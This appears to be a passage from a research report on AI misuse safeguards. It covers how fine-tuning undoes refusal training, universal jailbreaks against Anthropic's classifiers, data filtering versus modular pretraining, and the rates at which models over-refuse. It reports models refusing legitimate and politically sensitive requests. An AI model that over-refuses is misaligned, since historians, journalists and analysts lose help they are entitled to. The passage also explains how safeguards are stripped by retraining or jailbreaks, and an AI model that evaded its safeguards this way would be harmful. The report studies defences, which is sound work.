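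A model's refusals reflect how it uses its knowledge, and further training can change that quickly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused almost every harmful request and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples of ordinary tasks. Afterwards, the models gave unsafe answers to up to 85.7% of harmful requests. By comparison, models trained on a science quiz lost only about 10% of their accuracy after similar fine-tuning.

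Earlier researchers had blamed the damage on a few unusual training examples whose adjustments to the model conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues found that random examples, and even examples chosen to conflict as little as possible, did about as much damage. They propose that a model learns to represent harmful content in pretraining, and that refusal training mainly adds a route from those representations to a refusal. Most of that route lies close to the output, where small adjustments can disrupt it.

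To test this, they read off the model's leading candidates for the first word of its answer at each successive layer. They then calculated

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word.

The model starts to refuse if the margin is positive at the last layer, meaning that refusal words score higher than compliance words. The fine-tuned model still had a refusal signal, since its score for refusal words rose through the layers, but its score for compliance words rose earlier and went higher. The model's sensitivity to small parameter changes in its last layer increased 11.2 times for refusals, compared with about 1.2 times for the science quiz.

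This explains why the damage is easy to repair. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting each answer with a fixed phrase typical of refusals halved the rate of unsafe answers. A company that hosts its own model can therefore retest it after every update and repair any damage, but someone who has downloaded the model and wants harmful answers has no reason to do so.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in two models, though less than harmful data did. In the *Safety Pretraining* experiments, mathematics training similarly undid most of the benefit of refusal training. According to *Deep Ignorance*, post-training safeguards have generally struggled to resist more than a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning, whereas its filtered models still showed some resistance after 10,000 steps.

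Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, so customers can retrain a model without having its weights. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, point out that the developer may not be able to inspect all of a customer's data, and that a retrained model can still do its intended task well, which hides the loss of safety. They tested several ways of strengthening a model in advance. With the one that best preserved refusals, the model still refused five of ten test prompts after an attack, but a test this small is weak evidence about which defense is best.

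### Historians, journalists, moderators and security staff

People who work on conflict often need to ask about attacks, and a model that refuses these requests is over-refusing. A historian may want to know how a bomb plot was supposed to work, and a journalist may need to check whether a leaked manual is genuine. A content moderator may have to decode an extremist slogan, and a security analyst may need to know whether an exploit affects a company's servers.

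Reflection's test separates clearly harmless requests from "gray area" ones that are acceptable but may call for limited detail or professional oversight. Most of these professionals' questions would probably fall into the gray area.

| Kind of request | What Beam should do | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7% |
| Gray area, acceptable | Answer | 70.8% |
| Gray area, harmful | Refuse or pivot | 83.4% |
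| Clearly harmful | Refuse or pivot | 94.7% |

Beam failed to answer about 29% of the acceptable gray-area requests. The figures cover all 15 categories of harm, including fraud and sexual content, and don't separate users by profession, so the rate for historians or security staff could differ.

Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a model doesn't answer may be legitimate. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects and 100 of them are harmful. At Beam's average rates, it would refuse or redirect about 89 of the harmful requests and fail to answer about 1,830 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 95% of the unanswered requests would be harmless. The true share of harmful requests is unknown, but an accurate filter deletes mostly harmless documents for the same reason, because harmful documents are rare.

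Larger models may be better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. When Reflection increased its safety copy from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and method, over-refusals fell by 48.7%, while the success rate on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%.

A model usually can't check who is asking. Tech Against Terrorism found that models complied with many more requests for help with terrorism when the user claimed to be a researcher. Anyone can make that claim to get help, but a model that ignores it also turns away real researchers.

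Some refusals have more to do with politics than with danger. Dai and colleagues prompted models with material from Wikipedia articles, and DeepSeek's model refused about 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Refusals were more common on free speech and liberalism in China when the prompts were in English, and on the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule when they were in Chinese. Refusals can therefore seriously obstruct a historian of modern China even when the average rate is low.

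*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) defines censorship as refusals tied to suppressing politically sensitive content. It excludes "soft" censorship, such as leaving facts out, because this doesn't produce a refusal. Filtering doesn't produce one either. A historian who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a model trained without the relevant documents may give a thin or wrong answer with no warning, as the models trained without medical text did about bone cysts. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct, because the developer can adjust post-training or exempt the user, whereas restoring deleted documents means training on them.

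### Screening the conversation

Developers of hosted models can also add a deployment classifier, a separate model that screens users' messages and the main model's replies and blocks harmful exchanges. It doesn't change what the main model knows or how likely it is to refuse.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers introduced with Claude Opus 4. To build them, the company wrote a policy that divides uses into those that are prohibited, those that are permissible but related to the threat, and those that are clearly permissible. It had a model generate example conversations of each kind and fine-tuned language models on those conversations. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

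The classifiers' main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's safeguards across a whole subject. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which participants tried to get past an earlier set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got through all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. In an earlier study with 405 invited participants, more than 3,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak that drew out answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's.

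Averaged over the eight questions, the successful answers also contained only about 70% as many of the expected details as answers from a model without safeguards. But Anthropic notes that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they could probably have got more detail. On one question, the participants' answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

These results are for a prototype. The classifiers Anthropic deployed are smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they may be easier to get past. Anthropic acknowledges that they will still block some legitimate conversations, but expects this to affect only a narrow range of traffic.

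For most terrorism, the range of threats the system covers matters more than how well it protects against them. Anthropic built the system around weapons projects that take weeks or months and require dozens of questions. It isn't meant to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, and Anthropic says it gives less protection against threats that need only a little guidance. Simple attacks with a vehicle or a knife need little guidance, so a classifier for them would have to work differently and screen a great many innocent questions about cars and crowds.

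Unlike a model, a developer can check who a user is. Anthropic exempts some organizations from the classifiers after reviewing their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. This should suit a university laboratory, but a freelance journalist or independent historian would find it much harder to qualify.

### Why Anthropic relies on classifiers

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained in a 2026 post on X why the company had decided against filtering as its main protection against chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that filtering is attractive because a model can't reveal dangerous information it doesn't know, even if someone jailbreaks it or steals its weights.

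But Wei reported that removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and to work it would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering that material too and found it didn't give enough assurance. Classifiers seemed to give strong protection and are easier to update when someone finds a new jailbreak. Wei limited the argument to these weapons, and thought filtering might still make sense for subjects with little legitimate use.

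Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but thought it left out details other researchers would need to judge it. Wei hadn't said how much dangerous ability fell compared with ability in neighboring science, whether the filter was a simple word list or something more careful, or how deleted documents were replaced. O'Brien's team had found that the choice of replacement matters, because adding extra general biology prevented most of the harm to legitimate knowledge. O'Brien also asked whether the tests were exam questions or realistic tasks, and whether Anthropic had run all of the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

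Anthropic's published experiment doesn't settle this. Chen and colleagues concluded that filtering can improve safety without severely compromising usefulness, but a reader could fairly call the three-point fall they found on weapons questions small. Wei didn't say whether the post referred to that experiment or to later ones on larger models.

Wei's point about search is harder to answer. Another participant in the online discussion argued that even a perfectly filtered model could find the missing text online, so the developer would need another safeguard, such as monitoring, to stop it from using what it finds. If the monitoring works, the participant argued, the filter is unnecessary. But monitoring can fail, as it did when four people got through all eight questions in Anthropic's own challenge, so a filter is still worth having if it makes misuse harder when that happens. The *Frontier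 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise recommends combining filtering with other defenses.

The dilemma also applies only to a model whose developer controls how people use it. O'Brien pointed out that closed models have safeguards in post-training and deployment, which anyone running an open-weight model can remove. EleutherAI likewise says in its account of *Deep Ignorance* that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only where users reach the model through interfaces the developer monitors. Wei's conclusion may well hold for Claude without holding for open-weight models.

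Model size could also affect how filtering compares with refusal training. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need increasingly extensive filtering. O'Brien said a study of how filtering scales would answer many of the open questions, but that a lack of computing power had held it up.

### A general model and a restricted one

O'Brien proposed a way to filter data without making models less useful to scientists. A developer would pretrain and midtrain one model on filtered data, then make two versions of it. More than 99% of users would get the general version, which might be useful for work up to about the level of a first-year doctoral student. The developer would train the other version further on the deleted documents and offer it only to registered users, such as biologists.

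Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, argue that running separate versions is inefficient when few people use some of them. Their method, called GRAM, builds the restricted knowledge into removable parts of a single model. It adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. The output of a layer is

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

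where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. Text about virology always trains the virology module, but adjusts the shared core only part of the time, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. Deleting the module removes it. The idea is close to the reserved parameters that Shilov and colleagues used, extended to several subjects at once.

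The researchers tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Four switches give 16 possible versions of the model from one training run, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research. Deleting a subject's module removed the ability about as well as never training on that subject. When some of the sensitive text had no label, GRAM removed the ability far better than filtering did, which could help with documents a classifier misses.

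The researchers also repeated the comparison with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects but stayed small on everything else. This is encouraging for filtering, but it only partly answers Wei. Even the largest model is very small by current standards, and the experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out a task or look up missing information. The cybersecurity text came from academic papers, so the result may not extend to hacking skill learned from ordinary code or practice.

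An earlier test on children's stories shows how overlap limits both filtering and GRAM. A model trained with stories about deadlines filtered out still predicted them as well as an ordinary model given 65% of the training, and a GRAM model did as well as one given 61%. The other stories contained most of what the model needed to predict the ones about deadlines. Accounts of simple attacks probably overlap with ordinary writing in a similar way.

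Deleting modules also withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the test used only about half a million tokens. The researchers expect someone with much more data or computing power to recover part of the ability. A developer could release open weights with the sensitive modules deleted and offer the complete model to vetted users. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

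### What developers say they do

Public descriptions of filtering are mostly short. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, and its 2026 description of Claude Sonnet 5.5 uses almost the same words. Anthropic doesn't say in either passage which subjects it removed. A participant in the discussion of Wei's post wrote that Anthropic had filtered some weapons text from Opus 4's data, hoping to keep the model below the threshold for stronger safeguards, and that the attempt was inconclusive. Anthropic has said publicly that it added the safeguards because it couldn't rule out the need for them.

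OpenAI has been more specific about its open-weight model gpt-oss. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, quotes the company as saying that it reused GPT-4o's weapons filters to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biology, from the pretraining data. Casper and colleagues report that an outside test later found filtering ineffective in that model. Stella Biderman, the head of EleutherAI, told Goldman that companies reveal little about pretraining because of competition and copyright worries.

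Reflection leaves pretraining filters for individual harms to future work, but says in its section on cyberattacks that it curates training data to exclude collections of exploits, malware source code and practical attack methods. These statements seem to conflict, but could both be true if the second refers mainly to later training or to sources the company chose not to collect. Moonshot removed security text only from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

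These statements are about weapons and hacking. They don't cover how the companies treat extremist manifestos, war memoirs or state propaganda, so outsiders can't tell whether filtering affected a chatbot's answers about an uprising.

Few rules require developers to do more than train models to refuse. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but say that most risk management is still voluntary. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for developers of the most capable models to use safety measures that can withstand attacks such as adversarial fine-tuning, taking into account how the model is released. The code lists filtering training data as one example, alongside refusal training, screening inputs and outputs, and restricting access,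 and lets the developer choose. A developer of open weights would struggle to meet that standard with refusal training alone.

Practical difficulty is another reason for the caution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls changes to pretraining data powerful, but warns that experiments on them can be expensive and error-prone and that results arrive slowly. A company can retrain a deployment classifier in days, but a mistake in a pretraining filter may go unnoticed until the model is finished.

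### Choosing between the methods

The table covers three kinds of user: ordinary users, who ask directly; determined users, who keep trying to get past a hosted model's safeguards; and holders of the weights, who can retrain the model and run it without outside checks. The entries on filtering and knowledge are based mainly on evidence from biology and medicine, and those on propensity mainly on evidence from toxic language and general safety tests, so they are estimates for accounts of conflict.

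| Method | What is at stake | Ordinary user | Determined user | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Knowledge | Works for rare technical facts, poorly for common methods | Works until the user or a search tool supplies the missing text | Slows relearning, but the right documents can restore the knowledge |
| Filtering | Propensity | Reduces toxic output, but a very strict filter can weaken recognition of harm | Little direct evidence | No consistent protection in the one direct test |
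| Labelling or rewriting | Knowledge | Labels remove nothing, and rewriting removes only the details it leaves out | Same as for an ordinary user, though a search tool can supply the details | Labels fail, and omitted details can be relearned |
| Labelling or rewriting | Propensity | Promising in small models | Prompts that resemble the label may bring bad behavior back | Some benefit survives harmless retraining, but the user can switch off special decoding |
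| Refusal training | Knowledge | Withholds most harmful answers and leaves the knowledge in place | Sometimes fails under sustained pressure | Fails after brief retraining |
| Refusal training | Propensity | Works well, at the cost of refusing some legitimate requests | Less reliable, especially when the model acts as an agent | Easily lost, even by accident |
| Deployment classifiers | Knowledge | Block the subjects they cover | Can add many hours of work, but don't stop everyone | No protection, because the user can leave them out |
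| Deployment classifiers | Propensity | Can block praise for violence if the developer trains them to, without changing the model's attitude | Depends on coverage, with little public evidence | No protection |
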